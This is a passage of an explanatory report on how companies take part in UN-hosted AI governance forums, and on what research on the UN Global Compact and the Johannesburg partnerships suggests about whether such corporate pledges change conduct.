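# Corporate influence in UN-hosted AI governance forums and the record of earlier UN business partnerships

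## How companies take part in UN forums on AI

AI governance means deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence, and who is responsible for the harm it does. National governments and companies do most of this work, and the United Nations (UN) plays a smaller part, mainly as a host. By late 2026 the UN ran four AI governance forums: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and others; the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), 40 experts who write a yearly assessment; the AI for Good Summit, a yearly conference and exhibition in Geneva; and the AI for Good Global Commission (the Commission), a group of heads of state, company executives and UN officials. The Summit and the Commission belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

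Companies have some way to take part in each of these forums, which raises two questions: whether partnering with the UN changes what a company does or mainly improves its reputation, and who decides what the forums discuss. The Dialogue, the Panel and the Commission are all less than two years old, too new for their results to settle either question. But the UN has dealt with business since it was founded, and that older record is the best guide available.

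### Who convenes each forum and what it can decide

None of the four can bind a company.

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created the Dialogue and the Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, governments and "all relevant stakeholders" meet for the Dialogue for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. UN officials call such a process multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society, academics and technical experts may join as well as governments. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

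The Dialogue produces nothing beyond that summary. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event, the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaign groups, notes that the summary carries less political weight because it is not negotiated. The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 1,000 other organisations and, by the UN's count, over 3,000 people.

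The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, have a harder job because they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital policy that led to the Dialogue and the Panel. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) predicts that this task will shape the choice of themes and the way the co-chairs run consultations. Companies may contribute views, but the talks are between governments. At the September review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue on their present terms.

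The Panel has the narrower task of summarising existing research in an annual report. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a risk but may not tell a government what to do about it. Panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) described their first report, published on 1 July 2026 under co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. It covers seven areas, from the course of AI science to human rights and child safety. The Panel's next annual report will go to the New York Dialogue.

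ITU has organised the AI for Good Summit since 2017, with more than 50 UN bodies as partners and Switzerland as co-convener. It combines a trade fair with a policy conference, and includes exhibits of robots and brain-computer interfaces, competitions, training sessions and panels on national AI strategy. The Summit does not adopt rules, though ITU uses it to launch standards groups. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) lists Palexpo, the Geneva convention centre that hosted the 2026 Summit, as the venue for 2027. The Social Science Research Council's calendar entry, *2027 AI for Good Global Summit*, gives the dates as 21 to 25 June. If those dates are right, the Summit will overlap with a separate government-led meeting at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June, described in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

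The Commission is the newest of the four. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) presented it as an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with a group of politicians. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is the permanent vice-chair, and ITU staff serve as its secretariat. According to ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, its purpose is to find "practical pathways" to strengthen trust and support responsible innovation, while complementing the Panel and the Dialogue. The Commission cannot make rules, but it can collect promises, and ITU lists "forging the public-private commitments" needed to speed up the use of AI among its areas of work. The commissioners first met on 8 July 2026, during the Summit, and the overview gives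 no date for their next meeting.

### The Dialogue and the sponsored Summit

The Dialogue and the Summit are easy to confuse, which matters because the Summit sells sponsorships. The Dialogue is a General Assembly body. In 2026 the two met back-to-back in the same hall, the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July and the Summit from 7 to 10 July, and participants had to register for each separately. According to ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026), ITU organised the Summit and also led the coordination of the Dialogue with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. They worked within a joint secretariat that included two offices from UN headquarters.

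There is no evidence that companies sponsored the Dialogue, though the General Assembly's resolution allows such support. It encourages the private sector, among others, to support the Dialogue and the Panel through voluntary contributions (money or help beyond the dues that states must pay), on condition that the contributions are made public. The United Nations names four contributors for 2026, none of them companies: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. The list covers only help for participants from developing countries, so it doesn't show who paid for the rest of the Dialogue.

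Influence could also pass between the two events through people and texts, without any money changing hands. Panel members who had presented their findings at the Dialogue went on to give keynotes at the Summit, and ITU described the Summit's policy sessions as building on the Dialogue's work. Texts could also move from the Summit to the Dialogue. In July 2025, before the General Assembly had created its Dialogue, ITU held a Summit session with a similar name, "AI Governance Dialogue". *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarised that session, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) then offered the summary as a possible "valuable input" to the first meeting of the General Assembly's Dialogue. This doesn't prove that the summary was used, but it shows how a text from a sponsored event could reach an unsponsored one.

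The two events will be on different continents in 2027 because the General Assembly has paired the New York Dialogue with a UN forum on science and technology. ITU remains in the joint secretariat.

### The routes by which a company enters

Sponsorship is the most visible way companies take part. Microsoft was a sponsor of the 2026 Summit in the top, "diamond" tier, alongside the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi. Both gold sponsors were government ministries, from South Korea and Japan. The accounting firm EY and the publisher Wiley were silver sponsors, and Google, Lenovo and TikTok were "networking partners", a lower tier.

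A company can also join ITU itself. Besides its 194 member states, the agency has more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities, civil society groups and international organisations. Only states vote at ITU's governing conferences, but membership lets a company send its engineers into the groups that draft technical standards. It also gives the company a discount on the fee that ITU introduced for the Summit in 2026.

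Very few people can become commissioners. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, counted more than 40, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. ITU says more will join.

Panel members serve as individuals and do not represent their employers. The General Assembly excluded only employees of the UN system, so company employees may serve. No more than two members may come from any one organisation, and members must disclose conflicts of interest (financial or other stakes that could sway their judgement). The Panel may also consult outside experts informally, but the resolution has no comparable disclosure rule for them.

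Anyone can make a written submission. The UN received 1,532 from organisations and individuals before the first Dialogue, and says they helped to inform the agenda. A single company's submission probably has little influence unless many others make the same points. Companies could also apply to speak, and the UN asked that applications come from senior representatives. A stakeholder and a government co-chaired each thematic discussion. An online Partnerships Hub also displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments, companies and others.

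Standards work gets the least attention of these routes and may matter most. It is the only one in which company staff help write something that other companies may later have to follow. A technical standard is an agreed specification or test method. ITU's standards are voluntary, but one becomes binding on a company when a government writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract. In March 2025 ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large AI systems on which many products run. At the 2026 Summit it launched a group on trust in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Stokel-Walker found Huawei, China Mobile and the French firm Thales in the coalition behind the new work. He also quoted the head of another standards body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, on why firms take part: a standard "gives you credibility. It gives you access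 to markets."

### Business and the UN before the AI forums

Business has had a place at the UN from the start. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919 and a UN agency since 1946, gives votes to employers' delegates as well as to those of governments and workers. Also in 1946, the UN's Economic and Social Council granted the International Chamber of Commerce, the main body representing international business, consultative status, allowing it to attend meetings and circulate statements. From 1966 to 1978, agribusiness companies worked with the Food and Agriculture Organization through an Industry Cooperative Programme based inside the agency.

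In the 1970s developing countries, prompted by events in Chile, tried to use the UN to set duties for companies. In 1972 press reports revealed that the American company ITT had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming Chile's president, and Allende complained to the General Assembly. By 1975 the UN had an intergovernmental commission on transnational corporations and a research centre to serve it. Negotiations on a code of conduct for such companies began in 1977.

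Developing countries wanted the code to set binding rules on how companies behaved abroad. Industrial countries wanted a voluntary text that also covered how host governments treated foreign investors. During the 1980s, debt left many developing countries competing for foreign investment, and they became less interested in a code. Negotiators gave up in 1992, the year the UN also closed the research centre as a separate body. Business had lobbied against a binding code throughout, but the governments that first asked for one had also changed their minds, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

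Kofi Annan, who became Secretary-General in 1997, treated companies as allies. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 1999, he proposed a compact of shared values to business leaders. In July 2000 he launched the Global Compact, a voluntary programme in which companies pledge to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. Partnerships then spread through the UN system. The official results of the 2002 development summit in Johannesburg included more than 200 partnerships that brought together governments, companies and charities. In 2010 ITU and UNESCO set up the Broadband Commission, a panel of officials and executives that promotes internet access. ITU names it as the model for the AI Commission.

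The four AI forums resemble the UN Global Compact. Companies take part as partners, and none of the forums has a mandate to negotiate binding duties for them.

### Bluewashing, decoupling, capture and agenda-setting power

Critics of these partnerships use a handful of terms, often loosely. Two of them concern conduct.

Bluewashing, named after the blue of the UN flag, means using a link with the UN to look responsible without changing conduct. For example, a firm that pays people to label images for AI training would be bluewashing if it joined a UN initiative on decent work, announced this on the first page of its annual report, and left pay and hours as they were.

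Decoupling means adopting a policy on paper while practice stays the same. For example, a bank might promise that a human will review every loan refusal made by software, then give each reviewer thirty seconds a case. Decoupling doesn't require a UN link or an intent to deceive. The managers who wrote the promise may have meant it but lost the argument over the budget. Bluewashing concerns what a company gets from outsiders, so a company can do either without the other.

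Capture is the steady shift of a public body's work towards the interests of those it should oversee, so a single favourable decision would not amount to capture. For example, a committee that writes safety tests for chatbots might draw its members from chatbot companies because nobody else has the expertise. At each revision, the members might drop a few checks that their own products tend to fail, giving a respectable technical reason each time. After ten years, the tests would be easy to pass, even though nobody had taken a bribe.

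Agenda-setting power is influence over which questions people discuss, in what terms, and which they leave out. It is easy to miss because people usually measure power by who wins votes, and someone who decides what comes to a vote may never need to win one. For example, the General Assembly limited the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, so a delegate could win every argument in Geneva about safe AI without the meeting ever taking up autonomous weapons. Governments set that limit, and nothing in the resolution suggests that a company influenced it. Whoever drafts the terms of reference has agenda-setting power, whether that is a state, a secretariat or a firm.

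### The case for company participation and the case against

The best argument for including companies is that the firms building the most capable AI systems hold much of the evidence about them. Bengio, speaking for the Panel, said that AI capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", and a forum that excluded these firms would fall further behind. Companies also have to carry out whatever anyone decides. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by AfICTA, an alliance of African technology businesses, argues that business brings expertise, infrastructure, investment and experience of deploying AI systems.

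Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, thinks binding global rules are essentially out of reach for now. That leaves national rules and the companies' own policies, which companies apply to users wherever they live. If company policy already works as a kind of world rule, that strengthens the case for making companies explain it in front of 163 governments.

Critics argue that companies gain standing from the UN and use it to steer rules away from themselves. The same business statement offers some support for this argument. Its seven priorities all call on governments to act, mostly by investing in energy and data centres, opening up public datasets, training workers, and keeping rules flexible and standards "market-driven". Only the last, on policies for the use of data, comes close to proposing a limit on what AI companies do. Critics also object to the absence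 of other groups. An open letter to Bogdan-Martin protested that the Commission had no civil society or academic members, and one of its signatories, the child-safety researcher Sonia Livingstone, told Stokel-Walker that grassroots groups are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. In the view of Giulio Coppi of the digital-rights group Access Now, the Dialogue had warned of humanitarian risks, while the Summit, held the same July week, had spent its time listening to industry's idea of what "good" means.

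Both sides are interested parties, and their testimony about motives and impressions can't show that a company changed a text. Critics also tend to overlook that an agenda that suits industry may come from developing countries that want the technology. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars reviewed governments' statements to the first Dialogue. They found that states disagreed about human rights (the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them) and offered little on where to coordinate safety. The recurring theme they thought could deliver commitments was access to AI technology, which is also what companies with AI to sell would like governments to discuss. The agenda alone therefore can't show whether it came from companies or from developing countries. Successive drafts, lists of who sat where and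 records of who paid are more useful, because they can show a change and sometimes the person who asked for it.

Conduct is easier to study, at least in principle, because the Global Compact has had thousands of members for more than two decades and thousands of other companies never joined. But a comparison of the two groups can be distorted by a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined. If companies with cleaner records are more likely to sign, members will look better than non-members even if the Compact does nothing. If companies with something to hide are more likely to sign, the Compact could do some good and still appear to have no effect.

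## Did joining the UN Global Compact change companies

A company joins the Global Compact by sending the UN a letter in which its chief executive pledges support for ten principles. Large listed companies seem to adopt more policies and answer their critics more often after joining, but there is little sign that they make expensive improvements. Privately held companies may have done better, though the evidence comes mainly from one study.

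### What a company signs up to

The ten principles draw on four international agreements: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the International Labour Organization's declaration on rights at work, the Rio Declaration on the environment, and the UN Convention against Corruption. The principles are broad, and the UN sets no targets for any of them. The tenth, for example, commits a business to work against corruption in all its forms.

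Almost any business may join the Compact. UNGCMYB, its network in Malaysia and Brunei, lists the exceptions: companies under UN sanctions, companies the UN has barred as suppliers on ethical grounds, and makers of tobacco, landmines or cluster bombs. A bad record on pollution or labour does not disqualify a company. The fee is also small. Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, put the maximum at $20,000 a year, for companies with revenue above $5 billion. Membership grew from 400 companies in 2002 to more than 10,000 by April 2020.

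The main duty of companies that join is to publish a yearly report, the Communication on Progress. Under the UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025), it consists of a standard statement of support from the chief executive, plus either a completed questionnaire or the company's own sustainability report. The Compact's *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* covers governance, human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and the Compact neither scores nor ranks the answers. A company has to enter a requested figure only if it marks the figure as known. Companies that join in the second half of a year may keep their first report private.

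The UN Global Compact enforces its deadline for progress reports. Its *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026) gave companies until 31 July 2026 to file. The Compact listed those that missed the deadline as "non-communicating" on its website the next day, and it will expel any that still haven't filed by 31 December.

Under the looser rules before 2009, a company could go four years after joining without filing anything. The Compact made its first expulsions in January 2008, removing 394 companies, according to the news service CSRwire. Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014* reported that the 372 companies removed in the second half of 2014 were about a tenth of those due to report. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* gives a running total of 16,095. Not all of these are companies, because charities and associations can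 also join. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, noticed one large purge of these non-business members by comparing two monthly bulletins.

Every name on that list is there for failing to report. The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy*, last updated in March 2024, states that the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor or measure its participants' conduct, a gap that the UN's own inspectors have criticised. Anyone may write to the Compact's office to allege "systematic or egregious" abuse of the principles. Staff discard frivolous complaints and, for the rest, ask the company to send written comments to the complainant. They may then mediate, bring in the local network of members, or pass the matter to another UN body or to the Compact's board.

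The Compact expels a company over a complaint only as a last resort, when the company admits the abuse or a court or similar body has confirmed it. The office can also remove a company whose presence damages the Compact's reputation, and it may list a company as non-communicating if the company refuses for two months to discuss a complaint. Everyone involved is supposed to stay silent in public until the matter is over. When the political scientists Berliner and Prakash examined the system in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (2014), the Compact's website did not show complaints or their outcomes beside members' names.

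### Learning from peers, or shirking

John Ruggie, the political scientist who designed the Compact, knew that critics wanted a binding code with independent monitoring. He answered that the Compact was a learning forum, where companies would submit case studies of what they had done and discuss them with unions, civil society groups and UN staff until they agreed on what counted as good practice. Ruggie hoped that "good practices will help to drive out bad ones". On this view, a company breaks a norm mostly because it doesn't know how to follow it, or because nobody it deals with expects it to.

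Georg Kell, who ran the Compact's office, defended its lack of policing in a 2010 interview. Asked whether the Compact had expelled anyone for ethical violations, he replied that it "does not make judgments" and had deliberately kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn.

Economists and many political scientists start from incentives instead. Only members can use the association with the UN, and a company benefits from it whether or not it spends money on the principles. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the spending to others, which researchers call shirking. Berliner and Prakash saw the Compact as a good test of whether learning is enough without checks, because it relies almost entirely on learning.

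The shirking argument can be put as a condition. Let *c* be what it costs a company to keep a promise, *p* the chance that somebody detects a breach, and *F* the penalty the company then suffers, in fines, lost sales or embarrassment. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise if

*c* < *p* × *F*

A hypothetical textile company has pledged to clean up its dye waste, which would cost $2 million a year to treat. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a journalist finds the untreated waste, and the scandal would cost the company $10 million. The expected penalty is $0.5 million a year, so the company keeps dumping. If an inspector raised the chance of detection to 30 per cent, the expected penalty would be $3 million a year and the company would build the treatment plant.

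The incentives for the yearly report are different. Filing takes some staff time, a missing report is certain to be noticed, and the penalty is expulsion. The same textile company would therefore file on time every year and keep dumping.

In these terms, Ruggie's theory is that discussion with peers lowers *c*, because a company learns cheaper ways of complying and its managers may come to want to comply. Membership could also change *F* in either direction. A company that has signed a pledge can be accused of hypocrisy, which raises the penalty, but it can also point to the UN's name and present the lapse as out of character, which lowers it.

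The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a rough test of whether outside monitoring makes a voluntary scheme more effective. The programme began without outside checks, and researchers found that members did no better than other firms, despite pressure from their peers to improve. It introduced third-party monitoring in 2005. Berliner and Prakash cite a later study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, who found that members then began to pollute less than non-members.

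Thrall cites a count of programmes that join companies with public bodies, in which 13 per cent can monitor their members and 8 per cent have any power of enforcement. Cost is part of the reason, since a large company can have thousands of suppliers to check. Ford, a Compact member, reported buying from more than 4,400 sites in over sixty countries and having another 10,000 indirect suppliers.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

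In another invented example, an agency scores companies out of 100 for responsible conduct before some of them join the Compact and again five years later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Companies that did not | 50 | 54 | +4 |

Members were 10 points ahead of the other companies before joining the Compact and 8 points ahead afterward. A researcher who looks only at the later scores may credit the Compact for a lead that already existed. That earlier lead is the selection effect, which a method called difference-in-differences removes by comparing changes instead of levels. Members gained 2 points and the others gained 4, so the difference between the two changes is −2 points.

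The −2 does not prove that joining did harm, because the method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the Compact. Companies that already score 60 may have made the easy improvements before joining, or they may have joined because they expected trouble. In either case, they would have lagged anyway.

*United Nations Global Compact* (2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, covers large American and European companies from 2019 to 2023. Members scored higher than non-members on indicators tied to the Compact's ten principles, but non-members improved faster. Companies that changed their membership status during those years made modest gains after signing, mostly on human rights and labour, though some of that gain may only reflect the general rise in scores. A thesis is minor evidence, but its three comparisons show how the same data can give different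 impressions of the Compact.

Companies' reasons for joining suggest that those that joined may already have differed from those that did not. Orzes, Moretto and colleagues (2018), in *United Nations Global Compact*, reviewed 96 articles on the Compact and found that companies joined under pressure from campaigners, governments, investors, customers and their own staff, as well as to improve their image or out of conviction. Of the 96 articles, 51 had no data. Of the 45 that did, 28 analysed existing records, and the rest were mostly case studies and surveys.

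Several early quantitative studies simply compared members with non-members. Bernhagen and Mitchell found in 2010 that, among the world's 2,000 largest companies, members were more likely to have a human rights policy. Hamann and colleagues studied how the top 100 companies on the Johannesburg exchange checked for human rights risks and found that membership made no difference. Berliner and Prakash objected that neither study measured conduct directly or accounted for the possibility that companies that joined already differed from those that did not.

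### Large American companies, 2000 to 2010

Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 listed American companies over these years. Only 42 of them had joined the Compact. They measured conduct using data from KLD, a firm that rated companies for investors and later became part of the index provider MSCI. Every year, KLD's analysts marked each company yes or no on a list of "strengths" and "concerns". Berliner and Prakash added up nine strengths and eleven concerns in human rights and the environment.

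The distinction between the two matters because strengths tend to be easy to earn. A company could earn one for a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, whether or not it achieved anything, and the definition of the clean energy strength included merely acknowledging that climate change affected the business. Concerns covered problems such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions and major labour controversies among suppliers. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel had earlier checked KLD's environmental ratings against official records and found that concerns were associated with pollution and breaches of regulations, while strengths weren't.

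Companies that went on to join the Global Compact already had more strengths than other companies, and also more concerns. After joining, they gained about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than non-members did over the same years. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members were taking cheap steps and avoiding expensive ones.

They tried the calculation in more than a dozen ways. When they matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, the estimates shrank by about a third but kept the same sign. When they treated the ratings as counts and compared each company with itself over time, concerns rose by roughly 18 per cent, which only just met a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Strengths showed no clear change.

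Berliner and Prakash also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes companies more likely to join but has no other connection with their conduct. Their instruments were the numbers of companies in the same sector, at home and abroad, that had already joined. By this method, membership raised concerns by 3.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely companies typically differ), five times the main estimate. It is hard to believe that sending a letter to the UN had such a large effect. Perhaps companies joined in sectors where campaigners were becoming more active, and the campaigners produced the extra concerns. The instruments passed the usual statistical checks, but both rest on the same reasoning about peers, so the checks would be unlikely to expose a fault they share.

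Concerns rose in every version, so these data are unlikely to conceal an improvement. It is less certain that joining made companies worse. With 42 members, a few bad years at a few companies could move the average. Some concerns also depend on controversy, which can rise simply because critics are looking harder. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found no sign that members' concerns received extra scrutiny, though their test could not account for lasting differences between companies.

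### Private companies and consumer brands

Listed American companies are a small part of the Compact. Li and Wu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, studied listed and privately held companies around the world from 2007 to 2015 and counted incidents instead of using ratings. Their data came from RepRisk, a firm that searches news, regulatory and commercial documents daily in 15 languages for reports of harm linked to companies.

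Private companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining, but listed companies did not. *Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility* (2017), a University of Michigan account of an earlier version, covers 6,420 companies that had signed up and reports a fall of 6.3 per cent a month at private companies. This presumably means that incidents in a typical month were 6.3 per cent lower, since a further 6.3 per cent fall every month would halve them in under a year. Incidents at listed companies stayed flat or rose slightly.

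Li and Wu think shareholders explain the gap. In Li's example, the head of Patagonia, a private clothing company, can buy organic cotton and accept a lower margin, while the head of a listed company has to justify that choice to investors. But listed companies with well-known consumer brands did improve. This fits the shirking condition, because a household name loses customers when a scandal breaks and so faces a larger *F* than a company that sells parts to other businesses.

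Selection could also explain this result. Private companies have less to gain from joining, so those that join may already have intended to change. Li and Wu report that neither this nor differences in media coverage, country or date of joining accounted for the result. This is a single study, and incident counts include only what somebody noticed and wrote about. Still, it is the best evidence of any link between the Compact and better conduct, and it suggests that an average across all members would hide a real difference.

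### Companies that answer their critics

Thrall thought that researchers had been measuring the wrong things. Human rights policies are so easy to write that finding more of them among members proves little, and supply chains are so hard to clean up that finding no change after a few years doesn't prove much either. He chose a measure of intermediate difficulty, which was whether a company replies publicly when a campaign group or union accuses it of wrongdoing.

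The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, collects accusations that companies have not yet answered, asks each company for a response, and publishes the replies. Thrall studied the 1,515 requests made to the world's largest listed companies between 2004 and 2018. Members of the Compact answered about 88 per cent and non-members about 67 per cent. After comparing each company with itself over time and adjusting for several other differences, he found that members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply, with a plausible range of 5 to 24.

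To check whether members were getting easier accusations, he looked separately at 81 complaints that each named at least four companies. Members were again more likely to answer, even though the companies in each complaint faced the same accusation from the same group.

A reply can hurt a company's share price. When the South Korean trading company Daewoo International admitted using cotton from Uzbekistan, where there were allegations of forced labour, its shares fell to their lowest in several months. But flat denials and apologies with no remedy also count as replies in these data. In a 2012 letter defending a coal project, the mining company GCM Resources wrote that it continued to "embrace, support and enact" the Compact's principles.

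Thrall takes the result as evidence against bluewashing, since a company with something to hide would presumably keep quiet. He does not claim that joining caused the replies, but he argues that the UN's name makes replying less risky because a company can cite its membership as a sign of good character. Many companies did so even when their membership was irrelevant to the accusation, which resembles what critics of the Compact describe. Thrall's finding is also compatible with Berliner and Prakash's, since a company can respond more to its accusers without changing its behaviour.

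### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Companies | Measure of conduct | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berliner and Prakash | 2,950 listed US companies, 2000–2010 | Analysts' ratings | Joiners gained strengths and concerns |
| Li and Wu | Listed and private companies worldwide, 2007–2015 | Reported incidents | Fewer at private companies, no fall at listed ones |
| Thrall | The largest listed companies, 2004–2018 | Public replies to complaints | Members more likely to reply |
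| Radboud thesis, *United Nations Global Compact* | Large US and European companies, 2019–2023 | Scores tied to the ten principles | Members ahead, non-members catching up |
| Tobón-Orozco and colleagues | 271 Colombian members, 2014–2019 | Climate commitments in members' reports | No comparison with non-members |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Members tend to look good when the measure is a company's own reporting, which is unsurprising because the Compact requires them to report. Rating agencies that use those reports will pass some of that advantage on into their scores. *Between Substance and Symbolism* (Tobón-Orozco, Pla-Barber and Alegre, 2025), the newest peer-reviewed study here, examines the most extreme case. It set out to explain why Colombian companies rank among the Compact's top performers for reported climate commitments although climate rules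 in Colombia are weakly enforced.

One study found that companies with stronger governance, better information systems and more research reported more commitments. Companies that made more use of organisational facades, the literature's term for symbolic gestures that reassure outsiders, also reported more. Facades also strengthened the link between governance and reported commitments. The study didn't include non-members or an independent measure of emissions, so it can't show whether joining changed anything. It does show that a high level of commitment on paper may partly reflect skill at presentation.

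Incident data avoid this problem, but they depend on journalists, regulators and campaigners, who watch some countries and industries far more closely than others. A company that publishes more about its suppliers gives critics more to check, so its incident count can rise while its conduct stays the same. This would make the Compact look worse than it is.

The comparison groups differ as well. Berliner and Prakash matched companies on size, profit and, in one version, sector, but could not match on whether the chief executive cared about human rights or whether a campaign was about to begin. The American companies in their study that joined were also unusual for their time, since only just over a hundred American companies of any kind were in the Compact by the end of 2009. By 2019 investors were pressing large companies everywhere to improve, whether or not they were members, and that alone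 might shrink a gap between members and others.

Studies that compare old members with new ones can also mislead, because the Compact expels companies that stop reporting. If companies with ten years of membership look more committed than recent joiners, they may have learned from membership, or less committed companies may have dropped out.

### What the Compact's defenders reply

Kell replied that the Compact never claimed to certify anyone. If it exists to bring in companies with problems, some of its members will have them, so this is a fair answer to critics who only list scandals at member companies. It doesn't answer studies that measure change, because those companies were let in so that they would improve.

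Another reply is that learning takes time. Thrall makes a similar point, that even committed companies struggle to control their suppliers. Factory auditors take bribes, and they report fewer violations when the factory's owner hires them. The strength of local law also predicts factory conditions better than private promises do. The argument has some merit, since many members in Berliner and Prakash's eleven years of data had joined only partway through. But private companies in Li and Wu's data improved in less time, so slow learning can't fully explain the listed companies' results.

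Supporters can also say that the rules are stricter now. The Compact has shortened its deadlines and adopted a standard questionnaire, and the strongest studies use data from before the current rules. A study of the past few years might find better results. But although the changes make it more likely that a company will be caught if it fails to report, they do little about companies that report and still misbehave.

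Berliner and Prakash concede that strict checks cost money and put companies off, so a demanding Compact would have fewer members. A small programme that changes conduct might do more good than a large one that doesn't, but it might also attract only companies that had no need to change. The chemical industry's experience suggests that checks can work where there are factories to inspect, but nobody has tried them on a programme as broad as the Compact.

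### What carries over to AI companies

The Compact's record is relevant to promises AI companies make at UN forums, such as those the Commission plans to collect and those on the Dialogue's Partnerships Hub. It is much less relevant to sponsorship of the Summit, because a sponsor buys visibility and doesn't pledge to change anything.

The shirking condition is probably the most useful part to apply to AI companies' promises, since it doesn't depend on the industry. An AI company that promises to publish a safety report for each new model will probably do so, because anyone can see when one is missing. A promise to test a model thoroughly before release is easier to break. The testing happens inside the company, so *p* is low unless outsiders have access, and *c* may be very high, far above the cost of the textile company's treatment plant, if a delay lets a rival release first. A UN forum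 that lists both promises side by side would make them look equally reliable.

Li and Wu's finding about private companies may not apply to leading AI developers, even though some of them have grown up as private companies. The explanation for the finding was that private companies are freer from pressure for short-term profit, and a developer that raises billions from outside investors to pay for computing may have little of that freedom. The finding about consumer brands seems safer to apply. It suggests more change from companies that sell chatbots to the public than from those that sell chips or computing power to other firms.

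It will also be harder to find out whether the promises worked. Berliner and Prakash compared 42 members with more than 2,900 non-members, and the result was still uncertain. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and if most of them take part in the UN forums, there will be almost no non-participants to compare them with. Researchers would have to compare each company with its own past, which is possible only if somebody records what it was doing before it made the promise.

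## What audits of partnerships and pledges found

An audit compares what a company or partnership promised with what it produced. It doesn't need a comparison group, so researchers can audit AI companies even though there are so few. But an audit can't show why anyone kept a promise, since a company that promised the UN a training course and then ran one might have run it anyway.

### Scoring the Johannesburg partnerships

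The largest audit covers the partnerships that governments, companies and charities launched at the 2002 development summit in Johannesburg and in the years after it. The partners promised to help carry out what governments agreed at the summit. More than 340 eventually registered with the UN, which did little to screen them or follow up on them. A team at VU University Amsterdam built a database of the partnerships. In *Partnerships for Sustainable Development*, team member Chan (2014) explained how they were scored.

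The team recorded up to three functions that each partnership claimed, from a list of eleven that included training people, setting standards and putting existing technology to use. It then looked for fifteen types of output, such as research papers, databases, workshops and new physical facilities, and decided which types would count as at least partly fulfilling each function.

Suppose a partnership says it will write a standard for clean cooking stoves and train people to build them. A published standard would count towards the first function and a workshop towards the second. If the team found only a promotional leaflet, the partnership would have an output, but not one that matched either function.

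The test was easy to pass, because a workshop counted towards seven of the eleven functions, including training, campaigning and planning, whether or not anyone learned anything from it. But the team relied on documents it could find online or at partnership meetings, so a partnership that worked in a few villages without publicising it may have scored zero.

Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, reported on the 340 partnerships more than five years after they began. About 38 per cent had little or no measurable output. Another 86 had produced something, but their activities had no direct relation to their stated goals. In total, 211 were inactive, had no output, or were doing something other than what they had announced. At most 129 were doing roughly what they had said they would, and a single workshop could be enough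 to meet that standard.

Effects on the environment were rarer still. In a 2006 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 28 per cent of the partnerships that answered reported direct environmental benefits. The OECD's researchers thought this was too high and estimated the true number at three or four out of 32.

### Money and the choice of topics

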